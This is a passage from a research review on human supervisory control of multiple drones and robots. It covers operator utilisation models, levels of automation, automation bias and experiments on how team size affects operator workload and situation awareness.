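Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, developed the model further with data from 74 participants. They again found longer delays at high utilisation. Adding the measured relation between utilisation and delay made the simulation better at reproducing their results and at predicting results for a different mix of vehicles. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, explain that the model represents a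 vehicle's autonomy as the rate at which it produces tasks. A designer can therefore lower that rate to simulate a more capable vehicle before anyone builds it.

Starting late on an event delays the vehicle but leaves the operator free to do other things. The effect is worse if the operator also works more slowly, because each event then takes up more of the operator's time. Suppose 1.6 events arrive per minute and each takes 30 seconds, for a utilisation of 0.8. If pressure increases the time per event to 40 seconds, each minute brings 64 seconds of work. In a fleet, the operator keeps falling further behind until enough vehicles are idle to bring the event rate down.

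*Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) reviews mathematical models of this kind, in which recent utilisation changes the speed of service. Researchers have used them to work out the highest rate at which such an operator could complete tasks, and when software should hold tasks back. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) goes a step further and has the software suggest a rest whenever utilisation passes a threshold:

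rest = τ × log(current utilisation / best utilisation)

The constant τ sets how quickly utilisation falls during a rest. If τ were 5 minutes, an operator at 0.8 utilisation whose best level was 0.6 would rest for about 86 seconds. Vehicles have to wait during the rest, so it helps only if the operator is noticeably quicker afterwards. It is also unclear how general the slowdown is, because the maze operators spent slightly less time on each interaction when they had more robots.

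All these models need a rule for the order in which the operator handles events, but people don't always follow the rule they are given. A vehicle may therefore wait while the operator does something less urgent. In the Tomahawk simulator, Cummings repeatedly told participants that text messages were their least important task, yet many still answered every message before dealing with an urgent target. Those who kept typing more than 10 seconds after an urgent target appeared tended to perform worse overall. The correlation was modest, at −0.29, and Cummings treats the analysis as exploratory.

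### What an extra vehicle costs when total events stay the same

On the coastal patrol, 16 drones produced no more events than 8 drones did. The utilisation formula gives 0.4 in both cases, but the operator of 16 drones still has some extra work.

Part of the workload is monitoring. Suppose the operator has to check each drone once a minute and each check takes 2 seconds. That takes 16 seconds a minute with 8 drones and 32 seconds with 16. Adding the time spent on boats brings total utilisation to about 0.67 for 8 drones and 0.93 for 16. The event rate is the same in both cases, but the operator with 16 drones is close to the limit. If a reliable alarm replaced the checks, utilisation would return to 0.4 in both cases. How much work an extra vehicle adds therefore depends heavily on whether the operator has to look for problems or the software reports them.

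Selecting a vehicle may also take longer because there are more to choose from. A good display can keep the added time very small, as it did in the maze with warning icons.

Going from 8 to 16 drones hardly changes how often the operator has to reorient, or switch context. If events come from the drones at random, the next event comes from a different drone 88 percent of the time with 8 drones and 94 percent with 16. The largest increase is from one drone, which requires no switches, to two, where half of all events require one. However, the average time since the operator last dealt with the drone that needs attention doubles between 8 and 16 drones, from 10 minutes to 20. The operator will probably remember less about that drone and need longer to catch up. If this added 10 seconds to each 30-second event, utilisation from events alone would rise from 0.4 to 0.53.

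Hussein and Abbass report that people who switch tasks frequently respond more slowly and make more errors, and that multitasking adds most to workload when the tasks look alike or use the same mental resources. Controlling sixteen identical drones with identical displays probably meets those conditions. Cummings cites evidence that people become slower and less accurate even when they only consider switching tasks. An operator who keeps glancing at fifteen other drones while identifying a boat may therefore take longer to identify it, even if none of the other drones needs attention.

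None of the experiments above isolated these effects. Doing so would require varying the number of vehicles while keeping the total number of events, their timing and difficulty the same. Repeating the test of the larger number of vehicles with the usual number of events per vehicle would then show how much of the ordinary decline in performance comes from the additional events.

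## How vehicle autonomy changes the curve

The operator of 16 patrol drones has less to do if each drone can handle more events by itself. Greater autonomy should therefore raise the number of vehicles at which total performance stops growing. Only a few experiments have tested this directly by varying autonomy and team size together. Others kept team size fixed and compared more automation with less, which shows how much work automation removes and what new difficulties it brings.

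### Four ways to save the operator's time

As before, 16 drones that each need the operator for 30 seconds every 10 minutes keep that person busy 80 percent of the time.

Autonomy can lengthen the neglect time. A drone that steers around obstacles and picks its own next waypoint might need help only once every 20 minutes. The operator would then be busy 40 percent of the time, or could supervise 32 drones with the same effort as before.

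Autonomy can also shorten interactions. If the software drafts a new route and the operator only has to approve it, an event might take 15 seconds instead of 30, which saves just as much time.

Software can handle some events before they reach the operator. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and drills. The robots' detectors had to be sensitive, so they raised enough false alarms to overwhelm the one person who checked them. Software on the robots therefore tracked each suspected object and sent the operator far fewer reports.

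Finally, one command can serve many vehicles. If all 16 drones need a new search area every 10 minutes, and the operator draws one area for the whole group in 30 seconds, the task takes 5 percent of the operator's time. It would take no longer with 160 drones. The other three savings reduce the work per drone, but the total work still grows in proportion to the number of drones.

### Three classes of control effort

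Sycara and Lewis classify control tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of vehicles. They borrow their notation from computer science, where it describes how a program's running time grows with the size of its input.

Constant operator effort, written O(1), is the same for any number of vehicles. For example, an operator can draw one search area for a whole group if the vehicles have enough autonomy to divide it among themselves.

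Proportional effort, or O(n), grows in step with the number of vehicles. The operator approves targets one by one, identifies the victims each robot films, or sets each robot's waypoints. The robots operate independently, so each one adds about the same amount of work.

The operator's effort grows faster than the number of vehicles, or O(>n), when the operator has to coordinate them. Suppose two robots are pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to make the other robot push the opposite corner. The box then turns back, and the first robot needs attention again.

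The table gives an invented example, in seconds of the operator's time per minute. It assumes that coordination takes 10 seconds for every pair of robots.

| Robots | Constant (20 seconds per team) | Proportional (10 seconds per robot) | Faster than proportional (10 seconds per pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 6 | 20 | 60 | 150 |
| 12 | 20 | 120 | 660 |

Each class implies a different curve for total performance. With constant effort, the total should keep rising with the number of robots until no work is left, for instance because the robots have searched the whole area. With proportional effort, it should rise until the robots take up all of the operator's time, at six robots in this example, and then level off. It may then fall if the extra robots distract the operator. With faster-than-proportional effort, the total should peak at a small team and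 then drop, because an operator who can't keep the robots coordinated may lose the work of all of them.

Better controls also help less when the robots depend on each other. If the operator could do everything in half the time, the limit for the proportional task would rise from six robots to 12, but the limit for the coordination task would rise only from four to five. Two operators can easily divide independent robots between them, but if the robots depend on each other, the operators also have to coordinate with each other.

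Sycara and Lewis present the relation between effort and team size as a hypothesis. Some evidence for the steepest class comes from an experiment cited by Wang, Lewis and Chien in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, in which steering just two robots to push a box took up all of an operator's attention.

Most missions combine the classes. In a search, the operator might spend 20 seconds of each minute directing the group and 2 seconds checking each robot's pictures. The limit would then be 20 robots. Even if directing the group took no time, the operator could check pictures from only 30.

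### One or two aircraft, with and without an autopilot

Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, varied both the number of aircraft and the help the operator received. Thirty-six student pilots each flew one mission with a single simulated aircraft and one with two. Each aircraft had its own monitor, joystick and keypad. The pilots flew to ten known targets and reported what they saw there. On the way, they looked for camouflaged bunkers and watched four gauges for system failures.

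One group of 12 had no help and steered by twisting the joystick. A second group also steered by hand but heard the flight instructions and an alarm for each failure. The third group typed in the coordinates of the next target, and an autopilot flew straight there.

| Type of help | Bunkers found, one / two aircraft | Failures detected, one / two aircraft | Time to detect a failure, one / two aircraft |
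|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% / 40% | 85% / 73% | 7.2 / 10.9 seconds |
| Sound | 45% / 28% | 92% / 98% | 3.6 / 3.9 seconds |
| Autopilot | 92% / 79% | 93% / 83% | 8.3 / 11.2 seconds |

Pilots found far more bunkers with the autopilot, but they still found a smaller share when they controlled a second aircraft. The share fell by 13 percentage points with the autopilot and by 17 in the other two groups, a difference that was not statistically significant.

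Adding a second aircraft raised the total number of bunkers found, even though performance per aircraft fell. There was one bunker on each leg of a route. If each aircraft passed ten bunkers, pilots without help found an average of 5.7 with one aircraft and 8 with two. With the autopilot, they found 9.2 and 15.8. The second aircraft added 2.3 bunkers without help and 6.6 with the autopilot, so similar falls in performance per aircraft can accompany very different gains in total performance. These totals are per mission, however, and missions with two aircraft may have taken longer.

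The autopilot helped partly by flying accurately. Pilots who steered by hand sometimes strayed so far that a bunker never appeared on camera. Among the bunkers that did appear, pilots without the autopilot found 76 percent with one aircraft and 52 percent with two. Pilots with the autopilot found 92 percent with one and 79 percent with two. Adding a second aircraft thus lowered the rate by 24 percentage points without the autopilot and 13 with it. The autopilot may have made the second aircraft easier to manage, but with only 12 pilots in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

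The autopilot did little to help pilots monitor the gauges. Pilots who used it still took about three seconds longer to notice a failure when they had two aircraft instead of one, whereas the alarm almost removed this delay. Automating one task doesn't necessarily help with another, especially when the operator has to look at two screens. The benefit of automation was clearer when tasks on the two screens overlapped. Pilots without automation usually took longer to finish both tasks than if they had done one after the other, which suggests that switching back and forth slowed them down. This extra time was much smaller with either the autopilot or the alarm.

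A 2005 study by Dixon, Wickens and Chang used the same kinds of help. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), the study concluded that reliable automation could let one person fully control two aircraft, including their cameras, but unreliable automation could leave that person unable to do so.

### Approving the software's decisions or vetoing them

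Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested operators controlling one, two or four simulated aircraft in a target-finding task, at three levels of automation. At the lowest level, operators did the work by hand. Under "management by consent", the software proposed an action and waited for approval. Under "management by exception", it went ahead unless the operator stopped it in time. The researchers also varied how often the software's advice was right.

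With up to four aircraft, management by consent produced the best performance, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust, according to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues. More automation made performance worse. When the software was less reliable, operators trusted it less as the number of aircraft grew, but they trusted it more when they took an active part in planning and decisions.

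This seems to conflict with Cummings and Mitchell's four-aircraft experiment, in which operators scored highest when the software fired unless they intervened. But automatic action helps most when time is short and the software's decisions are usually right. If the software is often wrong, the operator still has to check every decision, and must now do so by a deadline.

The best level of automation may also depend on team size. Under management by consent, the operator must approve each action, so the work grows in proportion to the number of aircraft. If each aircraft proposes one action a minute and each approval takes 5 seconds, four aircraft take up 20 seconds of every minute and 12 take up all 60. An experiment that stops at four aircraft can't show when approving everything becomes impractical.

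Management by exception avoids that limit, but the number of mistakes the operator has to catch still grows with the team. If 5 percent of the software's decisions are wrong and each aircraft makes one decision a minute, four aircraft produce a mistake every five minutes on average. Sixteen aircraft produce one every 75 seconds, and the operator has to pick it out from about 15 correct decisions a minute.

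People often stop checking advice that is usually right, which is called automation bias. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Dunlap and colleagues, who tested teams of four, six and eight combat aircraft. In one experiment, operators got used to accepting the aircraft's proposals and attacked more objects that were not targets when automation was higher. The final design allowed only four aircraft per operator. The experiment is evidence that more automation can increase wrong attacks, but it doesn't establish that automation bias grows with team size.

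The same review describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. The system was operating by exception, which gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an attack. The veto rule was only part of the problem, because the displays were confusing and often wrong and the operators lacked training.

### Two operators with 24 robots

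In the subtask comparison, operators of twelve robots found about twice as many victims when the robots followed recorded routes. Wang and colleagues next tested whether software could plan the routes. They used the same simulated building but put two people in charge of 24 robots.

The planning software worked from the map that the robots were building. It estimated how much unexplored space a robot could see from each possible location, and discounted locations where another robot already planned to go. It then searched for the path with the greatest expected gain in information. Robots shared their plans with others nearby to avoid collisions and search different areas.

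Thirty pairs of people took part, 15 using automatic path planning and 15 setting waypoints manually. Both members of a pair could see and control every robot. Participants with automatic planning could drive a robot by hand only to free it when it got stuck. Each session lasted 25 minutes.

| Average per pair | Manual waypoints | Automatic path planning |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.33 | 15.86 |
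| Area explored | 639 square metres | 730 square metres |
| Marking error (root-mean-square) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Victims missed on camera | 43 | 70 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 18.6 seconds | 31.4 seconds |

All these differences were statistically significant. The pairs with manual waypoints couldn't keep 24 robots busy. On average, about four robots never received a waypoint, and about eight received only one set. The robots with path planning moved almost constantly and needed little help to explore.

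Operators who didn't have to plan routes covered 14 percent more area and found 29 percent more victims. Wang and colleagues attribute the whole increase in victims found to the larger area, because the number found per square metre did not differ significantly. But at an unchanged rate per square metre, the larger area would account for only about half of the increase. The rest could be chance, or the operators may have searched more thoroughly because they didn't have to plan routes.

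The building probably held only about 30 victims, so the 70 reported as missed must be a count of sightings, with the same person passing in front of several cameras. Adding the victims found to the sightings missed gives roughly 55 sightings with manual waypoints and 86 with path planning. Operators marked about 22 percent of the sightings with manual waypoints and 19 percent with path planning, so they missed more with path planning mainly because more sightings appeared on camera. If operators can't use the additional pictures, keeping more robots moving will eventually stop helping.

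*Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reports the larger experiment from which these results come, which also included pairs in which each person had 12 robots of their own. Path planning improved performance overall, but the researchers suspected that it weakened situation awareness. The evidence for this is mixed, since operators with path planning took longer to mark a victim and missed more sightings but placed their marks more accurately.

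The pairs who shared all 24 robots could organise themselves as they liked. With path planning, eight pairs controlled the whole team jointly and three divided the robots between them. With manual waypoints, three pairs worked jointly and nine divided the robots. The rest used a mixture. Pairs who worked jointly found more victims, but most of them had path planning, which could explain the difference.

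In *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli had 48 people work in pairs with 24 robots that planned their own paths. They assigned each pair either to share all 24 robots or to control 12 each. Sharing did not significantly change the number of victims found, but it lowered workload, especially effort and frustration. The two members of a pair also differed more in how many victims each found when they shared the robots. Gao and colleagues suggest that the stronger searcher took on more of the work, which a fixed division would have prevented.

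The researchers also tested software that prompted operators to move on after 30 seconds with one robot. One version only advised them to switch, while another switched robots for them five seconds later. Neither version significantly changed the number of victims found. The robots were already navigating on their own, so the operators' main job was to look at pictures, and hurrying them between robots did not make that easier.

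Both experiments tested only teams of two people with 24 robots, so they show that path planning helped at that size but not where performance would peak. With 12 robots, path planning might have helped less, because the operators could have kept a larger share of them moving by hand. With 48, the pictures might have overwhelmed the operators with or without path planning.

### Rarer but harder interventions

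Automation often takes over the easy cases first. Suppose half of the 16 drones' events take the operator 10 seconds each and the other half take 50, which keeps the average at 30. If software handles all the short ones, the operator has half as many events but still five-sixths of the work. Utilisation falls from 80 percent to 67 percent, rather than to the 40 percent that halving the number of events would suggest. An engineer who still used the 30-second average to set the new team size would assign too many drones.

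A delay can also do more harm after some events than others. Sycara and Lewis compare a robot that has rolled over with one that keeps exploring the same area because it can't get through a narrow gap. The overturned robot needs a lot of attention and contributes nothing until someone rights it. The other needs less attention and still sends back some useful information while it waits.

A person who rarely needs to help a robot may also take longer to notice when it does need help. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) tested this with 16 people who guided a simulated robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. Some drove the robot directly, and others gave it a series of waypoints. When the robot got stuck and there was no alert, people who used waypoints took significantly longer to respond than people who drove it. When a sound and a flashing icon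 alerted them, the difference disappeared.

The test used only one robot, with arithmetic in place of the rest of a team. It suggests that autonomy and alerts should be used together, but it doesn't show how the delay grows from four robots to twelve. Alerts for every robot could also create a new problem if many need help at once. Sycara and Lewis describe an experiment in which a list of all the robots that needed help aided operators, while a display that showed one request at a time, in order of arrival, led to poorer results. In a second experiment, putting the quickest repairs first worked better than order of arrival on several measures.

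After noticing a problem, operators still have to work out what the robot was doing. In the 24-robot experiment, operators took 13 seconds longer to mark a victim when the robots had planned their own paths. Wang and colleagues interpret this as poorer situation awareness. But part of the extra time could also have gone into driving back, because a robot that keeps moving may pass a victim before the operator can stop it, while one that has reached its last waypoint stays where it is.

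The aircraft experiment is one of the few that measured how long such tasks took while varying both autonomy and team size. Without the autopilot, reporting on a bunker took 18.8 seconds with one aircraft and 22.3 with two. With the autopilot, it took 18.9 and 17.4 seconds. Neither variable had an overall effect, so these small differences may be due to chance, but reports made with the autopilot were no slower with two aircraft than with one. It is unknown whether that would hold for eight aircraft.

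### Commanding a group

People don't always use group commands, even though these should save the most time. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 11 people each controlled three robots that had to catch three others in a maze. In one version, the operator could send the whole team to a point with a single command, and the robots stopped when they got there. Very few people used this command. More people used it when the robots chose something useful to do after they arrived, such as following an opponent. A group command may save little time overall if each robot then needs its own new command.

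Too much control over individual robots can also make a group harder to direct. Goodrich and colleagues asked 30 people to plan routes for three robots that had to arrive at their targets together or in sequence, while limiting the risk to the team. With one display, people adjusted the path of one robot on a map, and the software changed the other paths to fit. Other displays let them adjust arrival times or the level of risk. People had a higher workload and made riskier plans with the map than with the other displays. For this task, people did better when they set a goal for the group and left the paths to the software.

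The drawback of keeping an operator's effort constant as a group of robots grows is that designers have to decide much of the group's behaviour in advance. Sycara and Lewis report an experiment in which 32 people helped a swarm of simulated robots gather information that appeared at random places. In open spaces, software designed for the task did better without a person. As the spaces became more cluttered, people contributed more, and those who could select groups of robots on the screen and redirect them eventually outperformed the software.

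Robinson and colleagues found something similar with real robots in 16 search missions totaling ten hours. Teams with an operator found more objects and covered more ground than robots working alone, but scores were comparable in routine conditions. The robots acted by themselves about 70 percent of the time, while the operator set priorities. Operators stepped in to send robots to promising areas and to guide them through places where they were likely to fail. An operator who does very little for each robot can therefore still be valuable, but someone has to notice when the robots' plan is poor. Neither experiment varied the number of robots to find out how many one person can supervise and still do this.

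### Five, ten and fifteen drones in mixed reality

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) varied team size with drones that needed little routine help. Its interface runs on a mixed-reality headset, which shows computer graphics within the user's real surroundings. The operator sees a three-dimensional miniature of a city district, with buildings, drones and planned routes, and can zoom in on one drone, fly it by hand or draw a new route for it.

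Six experienced drone pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in varying order. The drones could inspect five buildings, avoid collisions and return when their batteries ran low, all without the pilot's help. The pilots relaunched drones after charging, rescued those that lost their GPS signal and changed routes when they thought it would help. The pilots had seven minutes to cover as many of 532 inspection points as possible. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session to ask the pilots what the drones were doing.

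| Drones | Points covered per drone | Total points (calculated) | Gain for each added drone (calculated) | Workload, from 1 to 10 | Awareness of drone status, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.6 | 198 | – | 4.2 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 382 | +37 | 5.8 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 32.1 | 482 | +20 | 6.3 | 0.61 |

The total kept rising up to 15 drones, although each of the last five added only about half as much as each of the five before. The task may explain much of this slowdown. If the drones never covered a point twice, 15 drones covered about 90 percent of all the points, so some drones probably had little left to do near the end, however well the pilot managed them.

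Pilots' awareness of the drones' status fell earlier, with nearly all of the drop coming between 5 and 10 drones, while output per drone hardly changed. Xu and colleagues say pilots can control 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situation awareness, but the lower end of that range fits the scores better. Awareness of the mission's progress fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.71 and then 0.70. The pilots still had a fair idea of which buildings the drones had finished, but were less sure which drones were in trouble.

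The number of GPS failures rose with fleet size, so the results combine the effects of more drones and more failures. The study also had no comparison with an ordinary screen or with less capable drones, so it can't show that mixed reality raised the limit. Its averages are rough because it had only six pilots.

Before the main sessions, Xu and colleagues used trial runs to estimate the fan-out. Each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds, and each interaction took about 25 seconds on average, which gave a limit of 10.6 drones. They treat this as an upper bound because delays and poor camera images would make real drones harder to manage.

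About half of the work in that estimate came from changing routes, which took 51 seconds each time and was often optional. Without route changes, the estimated limit would be about 22 drones. This may be why the pilots could still run 15. Several said they changed routes to improve coverage when they had five drones, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and dealt with alerts. One pilot instead set routes before take-off to prevent trouble later. Another said that for real flights, five drones would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it, and 15 were only for a simulator.

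## The effect of number alone when the operator only watches

The headset pilots with 15 drones mostly left them alone but still had to monitor them all. Watching a larger group may be harder even when it brings no extra work. A watching task can test this because participants give no commands. If each trial has exactly one event, only the number of vehicles on the screen changes.

### Which drone disappeared?

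Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed participants seven-second clips of simulated red, blue, green and yellow drones flying across a map as a flock. One drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip. After each clip, participants chose the missing drone's colour, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

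One drone vanished whether the clip showed 4 drones or 24, so a larger flock gave participants more drones to track without giving them more to do. Suppose a person can follow four drones at once and has to guess when any other drone vanishes. With eight drones, they would be following the one that vanished half the time and would guess correctly in a quarter of the other cases, for an accuracy of 62.5 percent. With 20 drones, their accuracy would fall to 25 percent, even though the event rate had not changed.

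Even in this task, adding drones changes slightly more than their number. A flock of 24 on the same map is also more crowded, so drones are more likely to overlap. Very small flocks may allow a shortcut. If four drones have four different colours, the participant can look for the missing colour at the end.

Hunt and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when the number of drones changes during a mission, for instance because some fail and others join. They compared clips that showed the same number of drones but came after clips with different numbers, such as clips of ten drones that followed a clip of eight and clips of ten that followed another clip of ten.

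The researchers recruited members of the public online. In the first study, 16 people saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones, and the number either stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw flocks of 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24, with changes of up to 16. The table compares clips after a change with clips in which the number had stayed the same.

| Change since the previous clip | Accuracy | Workload rating |
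|---|---|---|
| 2 drones | Little difference | Same or lower after increases, same or higher after decreases |
| 4 drones | No clear pattern | Same or lower after increases, mostly higher after decreases |
| 8 drones | Lower after every increase, higher after every decrease | No consistent difference |
| 12 drones | Similar to changes of 8 | No difference |

These results are tentative. Hunt and colleagues report standard errors but no significance tests, and each participant in the first study saw each change only four times, giving 64 answers per change. If about half of those answers were right, the standard error would be about six percentage points for each accuracy figure and about nine for the difference between two of them. A small change in number could therefore have affected accuracy by five points and gone undetected.

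The pattern for changes of eight is more interesting because it appeared in all three increases and all three decreases. If each result were a coin toss, all six would fit the pattern about once in 64 tries. However, the researchers had not predicted it, and they looked at several sizes of change. One possible explanation is that a person who has just watched 8 drones keeps scanning the screen in a way that worked for 8 but is too slow for 16.

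### How the previous team affects workload ratings

Hunt and colleagues explain the workload ratings with three effects. After a small decrease in flock size, some of the strain from the larger flock remains. A small increase "eases in" the participant. A large change in either direction surprises people enough that the previous clip no longer affects their ratings.

The participants' comments support only some of this. Several felt relieved when the number dropped, and one said it gave their brain "a second to relax". They described big increases as stressful. They also rated increases as slightly more surprising than decreases (about 2.3 versus 1.9 on a five-point scale). They seldom mentioned that small increases were easier.

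It is also unclear whether Hunt and colleagues' first prediction was a reset. In the introduction to a preprint, they predicted that larger jumps would make workload ratings differ more from those given without a change. The differences instead disappeared, and Hunt and colleagues predicted a reset in the published version. However, the preprint's abstract already described a reset.

A simpler explanation is that people partly repeat their last answer. Suppose someone has just rated a flock of ten at 4 out of 7. A flock of eight may feel only slightly easier, so they choose 4 again, although they would have chosen 3 if they had been watching eight all along. The same habit would make ratings too low after a small increase. After a jump from eight drones to twenty, the difference is obvious, so they choose a new rating. This would produce all three workload results without any lasting strain,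 and the published results can't rule it out.

The order in which an experimenter presents team sizes can shift the ratings. Suppose the true ratings for 4, 8 and 12 robots are 3, 4 and 5, and each rating is 0.3 too low after an increase in team size and 0.3 too high after a decrease. Participants who go from small teams to large ones would rate the three sizes 3, 3.7 and 4.7. Those who go from large to small would rate the same sizes 3.3, 4.3 and 5. In both cases, the measured difference between 4 and 12 robots is 1.7 points instead of 2.

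Experimenters usually deal with order effects by varying the order across participants. In this example, that would correct the average for eight robots but not for the smallest and largest teams. Participants who switch to the smallest team always come from a larger one, so its average rating would still be too high. The largest team's average would still be too low, so workload would seem to rise less steeply than it really does. Having participants control each team size twice in a row and using only the second rating would avoid most of the problem.

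It is unclear how much this matters for the experiments on controlling robots. The Pittsburgh team sizes differed by four robots, a difference within the range where the previous clip affected ratings. But those participants worked with each team for much longer than seven seconds, and any influence of the previous team may have worn off before they filled in the workload questionnaire.

When the number of vehicles changes during a mission, Hunt and colleagues suggest adding them a few at a time and removing them in larger groups. The advice on adding vehicles has better support, because accuracy fell after large increases and workload ratings were no higher after small ones. Removing several vehicles at once would help only if the lingering strain is real and lasts more than a few seconds. It would also mean taking working vehicles out of use earlier than necessary.

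### Moving robots on a laboratory floor

Podevijn, Mathews and colleagues (2016) had 24 people watch groups of 1, 3 and 24 small, real robots moving in front of them. They measured each person's heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with stress or excitement. The number of robots significantly affected people's physical and emotional state, and people reported higher arousal with more robots.

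The order of the groups makes this result harder to interpret. Each session lasted 45 seconds and the group always grew, according to *Group size*, a description of the procedure from IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory that ran the experiment. One robot came out of hiding, then two more, then another 21 all at once, so surprise at that sudden arrival may have been part of the reaction to 24 robots.

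Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, avoided this problem by using a random order. They also kept the total number of robots in view constant at 15, each about 11 centimetres wide, in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.6 metres. In each trial, an odd number of robots from 1 to 15 drove around at random while the rest stood still. Eighteen people each completed 24 trials, one for each combination of number of moving robots and duration (one, three or five minutes).

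The participants had to keep the moving robots inside the arena by pressing a single button that made all of them turn. Each command took one press, regardless of the number of robots. However, 15 robots reach the edge more often than one, and a press that kept one robot inside could turn another towards the edge. The experiment therefore comes close to a watching task but does not isolate the effect of the number of robots.

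Perceived difficulty rose with the number of moving robots. The differences between most group sizes were statistically significant, but some between similar sizes, such as 9 and 11 or 13 and 15, were not. Arousal also rose, though less evenly. It was higher with 15 robots than with 9 or fewer, but not significantly higher than with 11 or 13. The number of robots did not significantly change how pleasant people found the task.

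Kaduk and colleagues suggest that a system could switch off some robots to reduce the strain on its operator, particularly late in a long session. Operators felt that five-minute trials were harder than shorter ones. The researchers also say that the number of robots had an especially strong effect in the longest trials, but they found no statistically significant interaction between number and duration. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a tired operator needs a smaller team, though that may well be true.

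The number of robots also affected people's sense of time. In an earlier experiment, time seemed shorter with larger groups and longer with slower robots (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of Human-Swarm Interaction on Subjective Time Perception*). The groups had 1, 5 or 15 robots, which moved at 0.04 or 0.2 metres per second, according to *Does time fly when working with robots*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

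The 2024 experiment found a narrower effect. Time seemed to pass more slowly with one moving robot than with several, but did not differ significantly between 3 and 15. People's estimates of a trial's length in minutes did not depend on the number of robots. They also felt less absorbed in the task with one robot than with most of the larger groups. Kaduk and colleagues think the results may differ from those of 2023 because some robots stood still, so people had to pick out the moving ones before deciding what to do.

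A distorted sense of time could matter when an operator has to judge how long a vehicle has been waiting. Some people in the maze experiment lost robots because they misjudged how long things would take. But the evidence from 2024 gives little reason to expect the distortion to get worse as a team grows from, say, four robots to twelve.

### Seeing a flock and finding one aircraft

Hunt and colleagues write that larger swarms can increase workload even in simple monitoring tasks, because people see more individual movements. They cite *Biologically-inspired human-swarm interaction metrics* (Harriott, Seiffert and colleagues, 2014) as evidence. The effect of number should depend on whether the operator has to follow each vehicle or only the group.

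*Motion perception of biological swarms* (Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues, 2015), by some of the same researchers, tested how well people recognise a group's movement. The researchers turned recordings of a school of 256 fish into moving white dots. Sixteen people memorised a short clip and then had to pick it out from another clip, with some of the dots replaced by randomly moving ones. People still chose correctly three times out of four when only about 7 percent of the dots belonged to the school. They needed about 18 percent to do as well when the researchers had shifted each fish's path slightly, which broke up the school's pattern.

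People seem to see a school of fish as one moving thing, so they don't need to follow each of the 256 fish. An operator who only has to check that a flock is heading the right way may therefore be able to monitor a very large one. Seeing the flock as a whole is little help in naming the colour of one missing drone, because the flock looks almost the same without it. Seiffert and colleagues suggest that displays could show a swarm's general structure instead of every member. Such a display would suit checking the flock's heading but could hide a lost drone.

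Operators who have to follow individual vehicles need to know where each one is. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) measured this with five professional military helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,265 flight hours. In a simulator, the pilots used a touchscreen map to assign tasks to uncrewed aircraft, starting with one aircraft and gradually receiving up to seven. Eight times during the 44 tasks, the pilots received a message on another screen to look at a particular aircraft, and an eye tracker recorded how long their gaze took to get from the message to the aircraft.

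| Aircraft | Measurements | Median time (seconds) | Average time (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The data are too weak to support Shillig and colleagues' conclusion that pilots can keep track of far fewer aircraft than the five to seven the researchers had expected. They base this on a rise in the median response time between two aircraft and three, but none of the differences were statistically significant, and with four aircraft the median was almost back to where it had been with two. The researchers attribute some very slow responses with two aircraft to insufficient training, and say the rise to three would be significant if those responses were excluded. But excluding slow responses from only one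 condition would favour that result.

The number of aircraft also grew during the session, so the pilots had more practice by the time they had seven, which could have hidden a real decline. The pilots gave orders throughout, so this tested their awareness while controlling aircraft rather than while only watching.

The recordings of individual eye movements are more informative. When pilots knew where an aircraft was, their gaze jumped almost directly to it. When they were less sure, they often looked first at a different aircraft, typically one they had just used, before correcting themselves. When they were even less sure, they looked from place to place until they found the right one. Larger teams may produce more of these mix-ups, but each one added little time. On average, pilots took only 0.22 seconds longer with seven aircraft than with two, while a single interaction in the maze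 experiment lasted about 16 seconds.

### When software can report the problem

Hunt and colleagues did not intend their vanishing drone to model a real failure, because software could often report a lost drone automatically. An alert that named the drone would remove the need to search, whether the flock had 4 drones or 24.

Even an alert that gives no location can speed up the search. In Celebi, Kaduk and colleagues (2025), *Brief non-spatial signals facilitate visual search and temporal sensitivity in robot supervision*, 20 people watched a group of small moving robots and pressed a button when one stopped. They took an average of 1.42 seconds without a signal and about 1.1 seconds when a tenth-of-a-second sound, vibration or both came at the moment the robot stopped. The signals also came at times when no robot had stopped, so people could not just press the button at every signal. The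 experiment did not vary the number of robots, so it is unknown whether such signals help more in larger groups.

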